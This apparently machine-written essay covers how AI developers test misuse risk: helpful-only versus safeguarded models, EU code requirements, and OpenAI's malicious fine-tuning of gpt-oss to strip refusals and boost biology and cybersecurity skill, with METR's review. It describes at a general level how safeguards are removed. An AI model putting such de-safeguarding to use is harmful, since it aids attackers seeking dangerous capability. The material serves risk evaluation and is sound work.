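| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to offer as an online service or release openly | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a restricted online service, but the weights must stay private and secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

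To show how this would work, they placed four models from 2024 in the table. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability from scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP, which the released models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. On open-ended versions of the questions that resembled dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about 50%, and the other three with 10–15%.

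If the developer sets the limit at 60% accuracy, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom right cell, o1 in the bottom left, and the other two in the top left. If the limit is 80%, none of the models counts as dangerous, and GPT-4o moves to the top right. Bowen and colleagues stress that these placements are illustrations, not real safety verdicts.

In the same example, assuming that a jailbreak removes 25% of a model's accuracy has the same effect as raising the limit from 60% to 80%, because 80% × 0.75 = 60%. This assumption would move both OpenAI models from the dangerous row to the safe one without any new evidence about them.

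One objection to the proposal is that a single convincing safety case should be enough. If the helpful-only model can't cause serious harm, it may not matter how often the released version refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests still help a company plan, because safeguards that fail on a harmless model will probably fail on a dangerous one. This is a good reason to run both tests, but it concerns future models more than the current release, for which a strong argument that the model can't cause serious harm would be enough.

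Another objection is that making a version of the model that never refuses is dangerous if someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access rules can manage this risk. The extra risk is probably modest for a company that already guards unreleased weights, because a thief who took the chat model could easily remove its refusals anyway.

### What developers have reported

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with separate results for o1 before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused and stated whether they had crossed set thresholds, but it gave no matching results for the released models.

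Google reported tests of dangerous capabilities only for the released version of Gemini 1.5, even though customers could fine-tune that model with no restrictions on the data. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 405B for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence, saying it had found no meaningful increase in what malicious actors could do. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of such tests.

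Outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, perhaps because companies did not give them anything else.

These findings describe models from 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since used helpful-only versions in published research. OpenAI's researchers used one of o3 in August 2025, and Zhu and colleagues used one of Opus 4.6 in 2026. A company that has a helpful-only version can test both it and the released model, but doesn't necessarily publish both results for each release.

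### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

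Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show that it complies with the law by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to models released from 2 August 2025, and the Commission starts enforcing them a year later.

The code's elicitation requirement is one of several that affect how a signatory can treat retained capability. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the relevant appendix requires methods that are at least state of the art and that match what potential misusers could do. Examples include fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time for each answer. A developer who tests only the released chat model with plain prompts would have trouble meeting that standard if likely attackers could fine-tune the model.

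The code also requires developers to include a *safety margin* when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that drew out too little of the model's capability, improvements after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. The safeguards must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, to a degree appropriate to how the developer releases the model.

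Developers must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For monitoring after release, the code gives the helpful-only model as an example but adds "if it exists", so this provision doesn't require developers to make one. It also exempts models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes similar access for testing before release, with an exception for developers who can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

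Finally, a signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The report also has to describe how the risks and safeguards differ between the versions the signatory offers or uses.

These provisions make it harder for a developer to justify lowering its risk estimate because jailbreaks degrade a model's answers, though they don't forbid it. A developer that argued jailbroken answers are too poor to be dangerous would have to leave a safety margin in case its tests had missed a better attack. It would also have to state that finding such an attack could invalidate the argument.

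### Adding hazardous skill to an open model

Assuming that an attacker can use all of the helpful-only model's capabilities is cautious for a closed model. This assumption may not be cautious enough for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study OpenAI's researchers conducted before the release of gpt-oss in August 2025, introduced *malicious fine-tuning*, which aims both to remove refusals and to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make separate biology and cybersecurity versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and further training seemed unlikely to change this.

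The hypothetical attacker in the study has strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The study examined whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level that OpenAI calls *High*. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that lets them create known biological threats.

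For biology, the main comparison was with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The researchers treated it as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts, so they did not lower the estimate to account for capability lost through jailbreaking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which gpt-oss and o3 performed about equally on average.

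The researchers also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the best at biology, but usually by a small margin. It was clearly ahead of all three only on a new test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

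This comparison favours gpt-oss, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way. Doing so might have reduced or removed its lead. The paper concludes that releasing gpt-oss could add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not greatly advance them.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. On harder tests that simulated an attack on a whole network, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The network tests show that the fine-tuned model lacked important skills, but they were too hard to show whether training had improved it.

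The researchers inferred from the comparisons with o3 that the fine-tuned model was below High in both areas. OpenAI considered this when deciding to release the weights.

### Why the original is no upper bound for open weights

A developer who assumes that a de-aligned model is "as capable as the original" accounts for an attacker who removes the model's refusals without reducing its capability. With open weights, an attacker can also give the model relevant training, connect it to new tools or improve the software that manages its work. The resulting system can be more capable than the helpful-only version the developer tested.

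In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so the extra biology training probably contributed less. The cybersecurity version improved less because the original had never refused those tasks and the browser rarely helped. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or misusing tools.

The original gpt-oss was therefore a fairly good guide to what the fine-tuned version could do in cybersecurity, but a poor one in biology. That may not hold for other open models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement, so a model with less of it might gain more from fine-tuning. A developer can't know how much fine-tuning would add without trying it or using evidence from a very similar model.

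A company can improve the safeguards on an online service or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Attackers can apply later training methods and tools to those weights, so a test at release may underestimate what they will eventually achieve.

### Limits of the tests

Every test of this kind may miss some capability that someone else could elicit from the model. The gpt-oss researchers acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools and didn't try further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

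Developers can reply by pointing to the other methods they tried. In cybersecurity, these included imitating successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, and none raised scores by more than four points. In biology, taking the most common answer from several attempts didn't help either. These results make it less likely that an easy improvement exists, but a method the researchers didn't try might still raise scores.

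Repeated attempts may also help an attacker. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker who could test ideas privately might accept that number, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed the methods of OpenAI's study and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. One urgent recommendation was to report refusals before and after fine-tuning, separately from failures of ability. OpenAI responded by adding results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing. Without these results, readers could not have told how much of the rise in biology scores came from fewer refusals and how much from greater capability.

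METR remained dissatisfied that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High, saying only that it had internal thresholds and made a judgment based on all the evidence. This weakens the argument based on comparison with o3, which METR describes as close to the threshold in biology. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so OpenAI's decision not to rate it High may have depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. If o3 was only just below High, it is less reassuring that another model performs about as well.

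The review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review, and could only make recommendations that were achievable in 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR notes that the study left out actors with more resources than its imagined attacker. For example, a biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the retrained version, which someone else could then misuse.

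The tests are proxies, and most use harmless questions about steps that would be difficult in a real attack. A model that fails at a necessary step probably can't carry out the whole attack alone, so low scores are fairly reassuring. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model could pass every test and still fail at something none of them measures. Bowen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by treating capability tests as lower bounds and asking decision-makers to leave a margin for error.

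The EU code compares a new model with those already available, exempting it from security requirements if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable. OpenAI's researchers gave this kind of comparison extra weight for gpt-oss, but they warn against relying on it alone. If each open release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say its model adds little risk, even as successive releases reach a dangerous level.
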